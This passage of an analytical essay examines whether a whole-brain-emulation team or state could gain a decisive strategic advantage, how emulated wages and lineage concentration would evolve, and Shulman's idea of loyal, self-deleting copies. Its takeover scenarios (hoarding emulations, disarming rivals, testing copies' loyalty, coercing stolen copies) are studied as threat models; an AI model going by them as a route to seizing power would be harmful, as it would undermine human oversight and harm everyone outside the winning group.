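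The 18-month estimate is for a whole economy, and a single team might grow faster. Hanson also calls it conservative, because technology in the model improves at a fixed rate regardless of output. In a variation, he lets technology improve with experience, as when a factory gets better at making something by making more of it. The results then become extremely sensitive to the share of output that goes to human labour. Lowering that share from 25 per cent to 24.1 per cent cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 24 per cent, steady growth is impossible and the economy accelerates without end. This threshold corresponds to k = 1 in the illustration above. Hanson prefers to assume fixed technological progress out of caution, which is reasonable, but it means that his estimate doesn't show that faster growth is unlikely.

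### Would a team get its own researchers cheaply?

In his main reply to Shulman, Hanson called the argument "a basic economic confusion". He said that a team that makes emulations for less than they sell for can spend the profit on research, but anyone else with money can pay for research too. Yudkowsky answered that whoever has the cheapest emulations gets the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review opportunity cost, which is the value of what somebody gives up by choosing one use of a thing over another.

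Suppose an emulated engineer costs a team $20 an hour to run and would rent for $100. If the team uses the engineer on its own design, it gives up the same $100 an hour that a rival would pay to rent an identical engineer. Yudkowsky said that the team gets its emulations "wholesale instead of retail" and that this advantage snowballs. Hanson replied that if buying wholesale from yourself were such an advantage, firms would join big cooperatives to do it. In fact, conglomerates tend to suffer from inflexible internal prices, and they usually become more efficient when they split up, unless staying together brings some other saving.

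Hanson is right about this example, but only because the rival can rent the engineer. Shulman's team keeps all its emulated engineers for itself. It still bears an opportunity cost, because it gives up revenue, but its rivals have to use human engineers or emulations that are too expensive, so they get much less research for each dollar. As Shulman said, sole knowledge of a cost-effective design would give a far higher return on research spending.

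He added that a firm might wait before selling even if it cared only about profit. Rights in a design are insecure, so a firm that sold emulations could lose control of the design, and competitors would then enter markets where it had expected a monopoly. Greed might therefore be enough to make teams hoard and reinvest, though Hanson had suggested they would do so only if they expected to fight a war.

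How long the first team would profit from delaying sales again depends on how fast efficiency grows. If efficiency doubles every month, a team that waits a month gives up a month's sales and can then run twice as many emulations on the same machines. If efficiency doubles every year, the same gain costs a year's sales, and a rival may be selling by then. Hanson's objection is therefore much stronger if growth is slower, as he expects, than if it is as fast as Shulman feared.

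Miller's point that a promising follower could borrow whatever it needed also holds, though it removes only one of the leader's advantages. Borrowing can get the follower as much hardware as the leader has, but the follower still needs time to develop the design. Shulman noticed that the leader could promise its lenders absurdly high interest but, if it succeeded, would be too powerful for any court to make it pay. Lenders who understood this would be reluctant to fund such a team, which counts against one of Shulman's own ways of getting hardware.

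### Ways to get the hardware

Bostrom thinks a team's computing power would at first grow roughly in line with its funding. The number of copies a team could run for a given sum depends on how much hardware each copy needs. In his example, a million dollars could multiply a mind that runs on a personal computer by a factor of thousands, but a mind that needs a supercomputer would be far more expensive to multiply.

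Current estimates of hardware needs put emulations in the second group. If one emulation needs at least 12,500 data-centre chips, a thousand need at least 12.5 million. No team could quietly borrow that many by promising riches to a few dozen billionaires or blackmailing them, the two methods Shulman suggested, without large gains in efficiency first. Bostrom thinks specially designed chips might bring a one-time gain of tenfold to a hundredfold, while new chip factories usually take several years to build.

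A team with no rivals could also rent chips cheaply, an advantage that neither side in the blog debate mentioned. Suppose that ordinary customers pay $2 an hour for a chip that would earn $10 an hour running part of an emulation. While only one team can run emulations, it can rent chips for little more than $2. Once several teams bid against one another, the price rises towards $10. Bostrom calls the lone buyer's position a degree of monopsony power. Yudkowsky was therefore partly right, because the leader would get cheap labour by getting cheap hardware. The advantage would shrink as soon as a second team could run emulations at a similar cost.

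A state could avoid the market altogether. In one of Shulman's scenarios, a country with a large share of the world's computers on its territory develops emulation in secret and assigns its server farms to the work. He expected governments to take a private firm's technology under national security laws, and thought they would be less likely to knowingly leave it in private hands than to let private citizens own nuclear missiles.

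*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarizes Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom expects governments that foresee an intelligence explosion to want to monitor or take over the leading projects. They could easily watch very large projects but might miss small secret ones. He also thinks that routes to superintelligence other than AI would probably need large projects, so an emulation project would be hard to miss, though a government might not understand what it was looking at.

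Nationalisation would make lasting control less likely for a firm and more likely for a state. The state could give the seized team more hardware than the firm could have rented. But this helps only if the firm is in a country with a lot of hardware. If a laboratory in a small country leads by six months, a larger state that learns the method could overtake it, like the follower with three times the hardware.

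### Outproducing everyone else

A team that leads in research doesn't yet control anyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to KatjaGrace's guide, roughly estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to compete with the rest of the world. He adds in a comment that even then it would produce only a modest fraction of world output.

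High scanning costs lower this hurdle for emulations. A project that already spends $10 billion a year needs only a thousandfold gain to reach the same $10 trillion of output. That would take ten months if its productivity doubled every month, and 15 years if it doubled every 18 months. In the second case, its rivals would have had emulations for about 14 of those years.

Another participant, diegocaleiro, objected that a team doesn't need to outproduce the whole world if it can defeat the main armies or steal faster than others can produce. Christiano replied that war also requires big investments in people and equipment. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal the world's resources and get away with it.

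Christiano's measure also treats all production as alike, but emulated researchers produce ideas and designs, while factories and weapons take longer to produce. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers this problem for a company with a monopoly on advanced AI, and the same arithmetic would apply to a monopoly on emulations. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and machines. A company that somehow acquired $1 trillion of it would need nine doublings to own more than everyone else put together. If rivals would catch up in nine months, its capital would have to double every month. The essay considers this unlikely and estimates a doubling time of about a year soon after AI can do all human work, though a later note puts the chances somewhat higher. With yearly doubling, a one-year lead in emulation would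 turn $1 trillion of physical capital into $2 trillion.

A large country has better prospects because it starts with a substantial share of the world's factories. In Forethought's basic model, countries can turn output into more workers, and their growth follows the same equation as the k = 2 case above, so the biggest country grows fastest and ends up with almost everything. But if the United States has 25 per cent of world output and the other countries trade freely among themselves, it is competing with a bloc that has 75 per cent and grows faster. To outgrow the rest, a country or alliance must start with more than half of world output and be willing to lose some trade.

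Copying is a bigger obstacle, and the essay's author is least certain about it. The leader has to make discoveries that others can then imitate. It would also want to use foreign factories, raw materials and manual workers, so much of the new machinery would be built abroad. Its own firms would compete to sell to foreigners, and only a large and well-coordinated government effort could stop them. The author concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others if it made that effort, but doubts that it necessarily would.

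A comment on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that leaks would fall sharply once AIs did all the sensitive work, because no human would know the secrets or be able to get near them. The commenter thinks that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow the world unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. This argument is weaker for emulations, because an emulated engineer is a copy of a person and may have sympathies of their own, as the Manhattan Project's spies did. The engineer is also a file, which can be sent to a rival along with the secrets they know.

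### Another industrial Britain?

Hanson compared the likely winner to Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began. He thought the leading firm's shareholders and neighbours might become far richer than Bill Gates, and the leading nation might dominate the world as Britain once did. But Britain was never a singleton, because other great powers remained independent and later caught up. Hanson attributed the small leads of early farmers and industrialists to leaks.

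Others have since made the same comparison about AI. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* responds to a version of it in which growth is continuous and spread over many projects, the projects trade with and steal from one another, and coalitions form against whoever is ahead.

According to Forethought, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during its long lead in the Industrial Revolution, which is three doublings relative to everyone else. A team with a 12-month lead would gain as much if its capability doubled every four months and nobody copied it. With Hanson's 18-month doubling time, the gain would be much smaller than Britain's. With monthly doubling, it would be about 500 times as large. The comparison with Britain is good only if growth is slow enough, so it can't settle the dispute.

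Shulman thought the result would be far more extreme than any historical empire, and not only because of speed. Britain had to govern through officials and soldiers with interests of their own. A state with emulations could test its copies' loyalty exhaustively and restore earlier versions if their values drifted. It could also use these copies to run military robots and watch the population. The copies might not stay loyal, however, and the comparison with Britain would then be more apt.

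A leading team wouldn't have to supply all the force itself. In the comments on KatjaGrace's guide, JoshuaFox cites the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and the Incas, in which a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Other commenters reply that the Spanish brought diseases they were immune to and that many local rebels joined them. The example shows how a small group can win by taking sides in other people's conflicts, but it doesn't show that better technology was enough.

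### Would the leader use its advantage?

A decisive advantage leads to a singleton only if its holder uses it. The usual test case is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, describes two ways the United States might have tried to make its position permanent. It could have threatened the Soviet Union with a first strike and launched one if necessary, as the mathematician John von Neumann advocated and the philosopher Bertrand Russell sometimes did. Or it could have set up a world authority with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed something like this under the United Nations, but Stalin rejected it because the Soviet Union could have been outvoted.

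The American lead may not have been decisive. Lumifer, another commenter on the guide, points out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and doubts that losing a few cities would have crippled it. If so, the United States had no chance at world domination to give up during its lead.

Bostrom gives three reasons why human groups hold back from using a lead to take control. People dislike staking everything on an even chance of doubling it. A group that seizes power also has to worry about its own factions. If 60 per cent of a population can disenfranchise the other 40, a majority of the 60 might then do the same to the rest of the 60. Finally, conquest kills people, costs money and erodes public support. Bostrom argues that fewer of these reasons would apply to an artificial superintelligence.

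An emulation team lies somewhere in between. Its members would have human minds, so they would probably share the human dislike of enormous gambles, unless someone had selected them for lacking it. The team would be less likely to split if the copies trusted one another. The damage done by taking control would depend mostly on how far ahead the team was. A state that could disarm every other state without killing anyone would have less reason to hesitate than the United States did in 1946.

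Hanson expected self-interest to restrain the rich and powerful, as it always had, because rulers usually gain more by trading with people or taxing them than by destroying them. Shulman replied that this restraint would fail if human labour became worth less than the cost of keeping people alive, because a ruler would then lose nothing by mistreating them. He thought most leaders would start by disarming others rather than killing them, and would still have plenty of altruistic reasons for mercy. He also thought a team might seize control for reasons it considered good. For example, social democrats or libertarians might decide that sharing the technology was the greater risk if they expected ruinous, unrestrained competition or feared that a dictatorship would seize control next.

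## Would a market in emulated labour leave many players or few?

A team that never tried to seize control could still end up supplying most of the world's labour if employers everywhere preferred its copies. How much of the market it could take depends on how copying affects wages and whether the second-best worker can survive on them.

### Why pay would fall to the cost of hardware

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. When somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, she accepts if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. She keeps accepting offers until the extra lawyers have pushed the wage down to her minimum. A few lawyers who think this way are enough to set pay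 for the whole profession. Many lawyers who want higher pay would lose their jobs even though the number of lawyers had risen, and a large share of those at work would be copies of the one willing to accept the least.

The lowest pay an emulation can live on is the subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of the hardware it runs on. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson describes the wage for each type of job as a sum of three parts, which can be written as

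w = h + T/n + m.

Here h is the hourly cost of hardware, T is the cost of training a template for the job divided by the number of hours the skill stays useful, and n is the number of trained copies. The extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job is m. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds.

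Skill would then earn very little extra, because the most skilled emulations can be as plentiful as any other kind, as Hanson points out in a passage from the book that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib (2016). Employers hire fewer lawyers today because lawyers cost more than janitors. If both cost the same, employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

Wages may fall gradually. In Hanson's growth model, human wages rise with output while machines are too expensive to replace people, then fall with the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, a job that pays $100 an hour when machines start replacing people would pay about $3 ten years later. With a hardware overhang, most of that decline would happen in the time it takes to train and install the copies.

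All this assumes that enough emulations, or their owners, are willing to make copies and have not organised to keep pay up, and that no authority effectively limits copying. It also assumes that hardware suppliers compete with one another; otherwise someone other than the customer gets the benefit of cheap labour. Suppose an hour of an emulation's work is worth $20 to customers, and the machine it needs costs $1 an hour to build and run. If anyone can make such machines, the price of the work falls towards $1 and customers gain. If one company controls the supply, it can charge nearly $20 an hour for the machine and keep nearly $19. The emulation earns only its subsistence in both cases, so low wages are not evidence that power is widely spread.

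### Limits that only one country imposes

A government could try to stop wages from falling with a minimum wage or a cap on copies. Hanson told io9 that a minimum wage would put the country at a disadvantage against others, and that the further it rose above the market wage, the more eagerly businesspeople would evade it by running hidden copies of themselves. Preventing this might require draconian enforcement. Desk work could also move to data centres abroad.

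A minimum wage law for emulations would have to set pay per hour that the emulation experiences. If hardware costs $1 per experienced hour, an emulation running at ten times human speed already costs its employer $10 per calendar hour, so a minimum wage of $10 per calendar hour would make no difference. Inspectors would also have to know how fast each emulation was running.

Hanson thinks strong global coordination could limit copying, but would need surveillance that is hard to manage. If only some countries join, he expects the emulation economy to develop in the few places that allow it, and those places to soon dominate the world. Shulman (2010) makes the same argument about regulation in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. Governments with stricter rules might drop them to avoid being overtaken, or a less regulated country might spread its values as it grew,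 possibly by force.

The pressure on countries that ban the free copying of emulations depends on how fast a country that allows it would grow. Suppose the permissive country starts with 1 per cent of world output, and the others double their output every 16 years. If it doubles its output every month, as Hanson's *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* suggests it might, it out-produces the rest combined in less than seven months. At the 18-month doubling time of his earlier model, that takes about 11 years. Caplan, in his review on Econlib, expects zoning, regulation and shortages of natural resources to slow growth, and would be amazed if emulations doubled the world's growth rate. If the permissive country grew only twice as fast as the others, it would need more than a century to overtake them. National limits on copying would be hopeless in the seven-month case, but could last for generations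 if Caplan is right.

### How a small advantage excludes a rival

Wages could fall to subsistence whether a million different templates are at work or only one. Shulman argues that when competition is this intense, even a modest productivity advantage would let one lineage outbid the others for hardware.

Suppose template A can handle 100 contracts on hardware that rents for $100, and template B can handle 98 on the same hardware. Copies of A multiply until the price of handling a contract falls to $1, which just covers A's rent. B then earns $98 on hardware that costs $100. Its owner can't make up the difference by cutting B's pay, because B already gets nothing beyond its hardware. A human lawyer who is 2 per cent slower than the best in town keeps her practice because the best lawyer has only so many hours in a day, whereas A can be copied to take on more work.

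B could disappear quickly, because anyone who rents out hardware can replace copies of B with copies of A overnight. If each lineage could instead grow only by reinvesting its own earnings, with A growing 2 per cent more per round, A would need about 460 rounds to go from 1 per cent of the market to 99 per cent. Copies of B with savings could live on the returns, though *“Evicting” brain emulations*, a follow-up to Shulman's 2008 post, notes that they would earn no more on their capital than any other investor. Copies that depended on wages would lose their hardware, assuming they did not resist.

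In ordinary trade, comparative advantage protects the weaker party. A worker who is worse at everything still finds a job at whatever she is least bad at, because the better worker has limited time. Copying removes that protection. Suppose emulation A can produce 100 contracts or 60 engineering designs on $100 of hardware, while emulation B can produce 90 contracts or 59 designs. If A and B were people, A would handle contracts and B would draw designs. But if both can be copied, copies of A take both jobs. B gets work only if it is better than A at something in absolute terms. If B could produce 70 designs to A's 60, A would get all the contracts, B would get all the designs, and both could have millions of copies at work.

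The number of surviving lineages depends on how many jobs differ enough to have different best workers. Hanson noted in 1994 that a large family of copies might do badly in trades that reward creativity, because its members think alike. He thought standardised workers might have an advantage in contract law, because clients would know exactly what they were getting. But a client who wants a second opinion gains little from asking another copy of the same lawyer, which leaves some room for other lineages even in a field where one lineage is best.

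Willingness to work on hard terms could matter more than skill. Hanson compares an emulation that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen with a copy that works for eight hours and then ends. The second needs only a third of the hardware for each hour of work. That saving far outweighs a 2 per cent advantage in talent, so a brilliant template whose copies insisted on rest could lose to a fairly good one whose copies were willing to end after eight hours.

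### What training does to the number of templates

Training also favours large lineages. Suppose it costs $1 million to train a template for a job, hardware costs $1 an hour, and the skill stays useful for 2,000 working hours. Training then adds $500 to the $1 hourly hardware cost if only one copy does the work, and $500/n if n copies share the training cost.

| Copies needed for the job | Cost per hour with one template | Cost per hour if two templates share the job equally |
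|---|---|---|
| 10 | $51 | $101 |
| 1,000 | $1.50 | $2 |
| 100,000 | $1.005 | $1.01 |

In a small specialism, a second template nearly doubles the cost of labour, so the market is likely to have only one. Its owner could charge well above cost before a rival found it worth spending $1 million to enter. In a job with 100,000 workers, customers could support two suppliers by paying an extra half a cent per hour of labour.

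Large jobs also have room for specialists. Suppose a new template is 2 per cent better than the usual one at some branch of the work, such as contracts for ships. If the usual template's training cost per hour is negligible, the new one pays for itself once the branch employs about 25,000 copies, because its own training cost per hour, $500/n, has then fallen to 2 cents. A bigger economy would have more templates because more branches would reach that size.

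The example gives little reason for one template to do every job. Training one template for a hundred jobs costs $100 million, and so does training a hundred templates for one job each, unless what a mind learns in one job helps it with the next. But one scan can serve every job, so using fewer templates saves money on scanning. Suppose a new scan costs $10 billion, which is near the low end of current estimates for each human brain map after the first. Spread over the first 2,000 hours that each copy works, the scan adds $50 an hour if there are 100,000 copies, but only 50 cents if there are ten million. While scans cost that much, teams would rather retrain a mind they already have than scan somebody slightly better.

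Hanson made a similar point in 1994. If scanning were very expensive compared with copying, or computers so cheap that even the earliest emulations ran very fast, the first few would have more experience, lower costs and a proven record. He thought billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might then fill almost all the jobs. He concluded that postponing emulation would produce more inequality, because hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

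### Research that helps one lineage

Shulman gives another reason why an early leader might stay ahead. A team could teach a subject to thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them, and use the best performer as the template for the next round. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most of these changes would do harm, but a few might help. Some discoveries would work for any emulation, while others would depend on peculiarities of the mind the team had tested them on. The more discoveries depend on such peculiarities, Shulman argues, the more a lineage's advantage accumulates.

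A template's lead depends heavily on what proportion of its team's research gains also work for its rivals. Suppose template A's team does enough research to improve A by 6 per cent a year, and B's team enough to improve B by 4 per cent. If nothing transfers between them, A gains about 21 per cent on B in ten years. If half of each team's gains work for the other template, A improves by 8 per cent a year and B by 7, so A gains about 10 per cent on B over the same period. If everything transfers, A gains nothing on B. Where the two templates compete for the same job, B is excluded even in the middle case, because a 2 per cent gap is enough and A reaches that in about two years.

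Research could also extend a lineage's lead from one job to many. A better way to teach contract law to A helps A only in contract law, but a change that improves A's memory or lets it concentrate for longer would help it in every job. This is a much stronger reason than training costs to expect one template in all jobs. But it holds only if such changes exist and work mainly for A, and no one has an emulation on which to test either condition.

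Shulman adds that the research has to pay for itself. If an improved template multiplied as fast as it could, it would drive its own wage down to subsistence and capture little of the value of the improvement. A lineage whose copies agreed to limit copying could keep the price of their labour up and fund more research without relying on patents, whereas other teams would have to stop customers from making unlicensed copies. In the 1994 essay, Hanson likewise expected some families of copies to centralise decisions about copying so that they could control prices.

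One mind can accumulate only so much. Hanson thinks engineers could make only a limited set of useful adjustments to a brain, because brains are so poorly understood. He also expects minds to become inflexible after at most a few centuries of experience, so a team would have to keep going back to a younger saved version. The team could keep improving its teaching methods, but each new generation would have to learn nearly everything again.

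### Hanson's thousand lineages

Hanson's estimate in *The Age of Em* is higher than a few dozen because the book assumes that emulations are cheap to make. He expects most emulations to be copies of the thousand people best suited to the work, and most wages to go to their lineages. With a trillion emulations, a number within the range he considers, a thousand equal lineages would have a billion members each. Hanson calls his conclusions about this world "educated and often weak guesses", so the figure of a thousand is best treated as a rough guess.

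His earlier blog post *The Future of Inequality* puts the figure at a few hundred, based on an analogy with brands. He cites a study of 506 food brands in 48 product categories and 665 sporting goods brands in 43. In most categories a few large brands had most of the sales, but the largest share held by any brand was 75 per cent. He expects a few lineages to dominate each occupation in the same way, but thinks that probably no lineage, firm, city or nation will hold more than a third of its respective total.

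Shops sell several brands of the same food partly because shoppers' tastes differ. If employers cared only about cost per contract, each occupation would be more concentrated than the market for a type of food. But there are far more kinds of work than kinds of food in the study, and the best person for one job is often poor at another. A few hundred or a thousand lineages seems a reasonable guess if scans are cheap and most research transfers between minds. If scans stay expensive or research is mostly specific to one lineage, that guess is probably too high.

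New lineages might find it hard to enter the market. Hanson expects members of a big lineage to know each other very well, go by a single name such as "John", and discriminate against less common types. But he also thinks the first projects would scan people at the peak of their careers, while later ones would scan young people, who learn better, so an early lineage couldn't count on keeping its place.

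### How lineages, firms and cities would be run

In Hanson's picture, emulations trust their lineage more than any other group. It invests for its members, negotiates their pay, gives them advice based on the lives of millions of similar copies, and is legally responsible for what they do. But in everyday work, emulations belong to small groups whose members come from different lineages. For jobs that employ very many workers, employers copy a whole group together. The members of such a group socialise mostly with one another, and they end or retire together.

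Firms cut across both. Hanson expects them to be larger than today's, partly because a manager running at high speed can supervise more people, and to have bigger market shares but lower markups. Lineages would buy stakes in the firms where their members worked, to give each side a reason to trust the other.

Most emulations would live in a few very large city-states. Cities might allocate space by combinatorial auction, in which a bidder can offer one price for a package such as a site with its power and cooling. Cities and lineages might also commit to decision markets, in which speculators would bet on the outcome of each available policy and the city or lineage would adopt the one with the best forecast for its profits or long-term influence. Strong central rulers would be more feasible than they are now, because they could run faster than their subjects and put copies of themselves in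 positions of trust.

Hanson thinks giving each emulation one vote would work badly. A copy running at a thousandth of human speed costs about a thousandth as much to run, so anyone could buy an election by running many slow copies. He suggests weighting votes by speed, which would require intrusive monitoring and come close to weighting votes by spending on hardware. He also expects shifting coalitions of lineages to dominate politics in many firms and cities. A lineage with a third of the votes would need only one large ally to have a majority. Within lineages, he expects favouritism to be a worse problem than nepotism is in human families.

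### Templates, owners and decisions

Writers on emulation often call a market concentrated without saying whether they mean the templates the workers come from, the ownership of firms and hardware, or the power to make decisions.

Suppose the world's best auditor is Ines, and three rival firms of equal size each employ 10,000 copies of her and no other auditors. One firm belongs to a pension fund, another to a government, and the third to emulations of other people. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly. Concentration here is 1 if shares are grouped by the person copied, but one third if they are grouped by the firms' owners. The copies of Ines compete with one another for clients, and none of them has any say in what the firms do.

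The reverse is also possible. One company might own the hardware and the rights to a thousand equally popular templates, for a score of 0.001 on templates and 1 on ownership. Owners may also not be the ones making decisions. Caplan thinks that biological humans would be "ultimately in charge" if they owned most of the emulation economy, and in Hanson's growth model, people can grow richer while wages collapse, provided they keep a fixed share of capital. But in the comments on Caplan's review, Hanson asks another reader to consider how much control stockholders have over public companies today. A single worker can also have several owners. Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as distinct property rights, so one party could collect an emulation's earnings while another directed its work.

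Profit could be one link between these kinds of concentration, but its size depends on the gap between the best template and the next. Suppose a job employs 100,000 copies for 2,000 hours each, and customers pay $1 an hour for hardware, or $200 million in all. If the runner-up needs 2 per cent more hardware for the same work, the owner of the best template can charge about 2 cents an hour above cost and make $4 million. A lineage could then fill every post in the profession and remain a minor business. If the runner-up needs three times the hardware, the margin is about $2 an hour and the owner makes $400 million, enough to buy a lot of machines and research.

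Lineages could also gain control by investing in their employers, as Hanson expects, or by winning votes for their copies. But the 30,000 auditors in the example, despite having the same childhood memories, would act as a single power only if they also shared a purpose.

### Would employers choose the most docile people?

Who becomes a template affects whether lineages could have any power of their own. In his review, Caplan asks why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He thinks that if they did, most of Hanson's detail about emulation society would be roughly the opposite of the truth. In a July 2016 post on Econlib, he adds that employers could use copying to learn exactly what a worker can do. He says they could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and then punish every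 other copy that fell short of what those copies achieved.

Replying to Caplan in *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson accepts that emulations may be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today. He notes that men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours of work a week between about 1820 and 1850 and were still recognisably human. He argues that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical work, and that the few hundred most productive people alive are the best available guide to emulations. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he adds that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that Caplan has cited no research to the contrary. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he argues that because the first scans would be fatal, a project would have to kill people against their will or find volunteers who expected decent treatment.

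Caplan answered in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend resources forcing them to comply. This identifies the disagreement better than the argument about robots does. Hanson looks for the template with the highest output, while Caplan looks for the one that leaves its owner with the most after the cost of control. Hanson partly answers this by claiming that slavery earns little when wages are near subsistence, since an owner who pays no wages must still cover subsistence and so saves almost nothing. But where a 2 per cent advantage decides who gets the hardware, a 2 per cent saving on supervision or a 2 per cent loss of initiative is also enough to decide it. Caplan is therefore more likely to be right about routine work that is easy to check, and Hanson about research, management and persuasion.

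Volunteers for the first scans could bargain for good treatment, but their bargaining power would weaken once projects had many candidates to choose from or could scan people without killing them. If Caplan's docile templates then filled most jobs, their lineages would have little power of their own, and there would be only as many independent players as owners. Hanson's ambitious templates would be more likely to demand shares and votes, and a lineage of a billion people with both could become an independent power.

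## Would copies of one mind act as a single bloc?

In his 2010 paper, Shulman argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He compares them to the cells of an animal's body and to colonies of social insects, where cooperation is so beneficial that evolution has produced members that die for the rest.

### What a team gains if its copies accept deletion

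People do their best work for only a small part of the day. A team could save an emulation's state regularly, find the moment when it was most productive, and start a fresh copy from that moment whenever a short task came up. When the copy finished, the team would delete it and give the hardware to another. For a longer job, a copy would first study the background material, and the team would then save it and start further copies from that state. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

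A team could plausibly get more work from the same hardware by running a series of copies that each start at their peak and stop after an hour. An emulation that works eight hours in every 24, at an average of 70 per cent of its peak, does the equivalent of 5.6 peak hours a day. The hour-long copies would do 24, or 4.3 times as much. If each copy spent a quarter of its hour reading notes from the one before, the gain would fall to 3.2 times. The team gets the full gain only if each copy gives up its hardware on time, because copies that insisted on carrying on would soon leave no room for new ones.

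Deletion also frees hardware in mass experiments on teaching and modifying minds, but the team could instead keep the unwanted copies running slowly on little hardware. A round that tries 1,000 variations and keeps the best leaves 999 unwanted copies, and ten rounds leave 9,990. At a thousandth of human speed, these would need only about as much hardware as ten ordinary workers. It would be harder to persuade a self-interested mind to take part. Most changes to the software would do harm, so a mind that expects to wake up as one of the failures has good reason to refuse.

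A team could also use copies to find out whom to trust. It could put them through psychological tests and staged temptations, and observe their software directly while they decided. A copy would remember a staged betrayal, so the team would delete it and give the job to an untested copy of the same saved mind. If 300 copies face independent temptations and none gives way, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that the mind gives way less than 1 per cent of the time. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million trials, which would cost $3 million if each ran for an hour on hardware that costs $1 an hour. But the trials cover only the temptations that the testers thought of. Copies share weaknesses in a way that the soldiers in an ordinary army do not, so an argument that corrupts one copy may corrupt them all.

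Copies that start out loyal may not stay loyal, because they have different experiences and may come to want different things. Shulman argues that members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted after a short period of work, before their values had time to change, and replaced by fresh copies of the same saved state. Any number of copies could then keep the same aims for as long as the team wanted.

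Shared aims would also help a team to control copying where courts could not. Shulman expects piracy of emulations to be far more tempting than piracy of software, because firms spend much more on labour than on software. Copies that put the group first would not copy themselves for their own benefit, and a thief could not easily coerce one by threatening to delete it. But the thief could start the stolen copy a million times, make each one a different offer or threat, and keep the one that agreed to work for him.

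### Why a mind might agree

Some people might consent because they don't think they would lose anything important by being deleted. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is being psychologically connected to, or continuous with, someone in the future, rather than being the same person. Connections are direct links between states of mind, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connections. Someone who accepts this may think that being replaced by a copy saved the night before is no worse than forgetting a night of drinking, a comparison Shulman takes from Hanson's 1994 essay.

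As evidence that such views are fairly common, Shulman cites the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which included a question about Parfit's teletransporter. This machine destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. When the organisers repeated the survey in 2020, 35 per cent chose survival and 40 per cent chose death. Much of this change comes from a wider sample and a different way of counting. In comparable departments, counted the same way, survival stayed at 36 per cent while death rose from 31 to 34 per cent. In 2020 the organisers also asked some respondents about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of these, 27.5 per cent thought that the person would survive and 54 per cent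 that the person would die.

A minority is enough for Shulman's purposes, because a project needs only a few templates. If scanning destroys the brain, people who regard it as death will mostly not volunteer unless they are already dying, so early templates would tend to come from the quarter or so who think they would survive.

A more serious problem is that neither survey question covers the deletion of a working copy. In both questions, somebody continues from the person's last moment, but when a team deletes a copy after an afternoon's work, nobody does. Its surviving siblings share its past except for those last few hours. Shulman acknowledges that the teletransporter question leaves siblings out, and takes the answers only as a sign that people are willing to adopt broad views of survival.

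Loyalty to a cause is another possible reason to consent. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects and commitments. Someone who judges acts by their consequences might accept being replaced by an emulation that would do more good. Shulman expects the best candidates to be productive and to hold some mixture of these views and values.

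A template who lacks these attitudes may still want her copies to have them. Suppose A makes two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. If B could give up an hour of computing time that would be worth three hours to C, A would want B to do it, but B will do it willingly only if B cares about C. Shulman concludes that A would want B and C to care equally about each other, and would train them to. Even a selfish template therefore has a good reason to found a close family. This doesn't give the family a reason to serve an employer or a state, and since A cares about B and C, she has no obvious reason to want either of them to accept deletion lightly.

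### Shared values and coordinated action

Hanson replied in 2011 with a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepted that creatures who share values can coordinate better, but thought that the improvement might be small and that shared values would be hard to achieve and maintain. He noted that in both biology and human organisations, values are better integrated in small units than in large ones. A single brain has more consistent values than a family or a species, and a team or firm has more consistent values than a nation. Even if more sharing were worth the effort, he argued, groups with shared values would become only a bit larger than they are now.

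The pattern is weaker evidence about copies than about people. Large human groups may disagree because their members start out different, whereas copies start out the same. The human body, the kind of example Shulman uses, has tens of trillions of cells that share their genes and mostly cooperate. An ordinary body cell gains little by competing with the others, because it can't start a new body. A lineage could put its members in a similar position by keeping all its saved minds in one archive and preventing working copies from copying themselves. This kind of control can fail, as the body's control over its cells does in cancer.

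Hanson's stronger point is that minds with identical values can still coordinate badly. If two copies have just started from the same state and must search two different buildings without conferring, they may well both choose the same one. Two strangers choosing at random would cover both buildings half the time. Numbering the copies solves this problem, but it doesn't help them find out which of a million jobs most needs doing. A billion copies who all want their lineage to prosper still have to gather local facts, report them and settle who decides.

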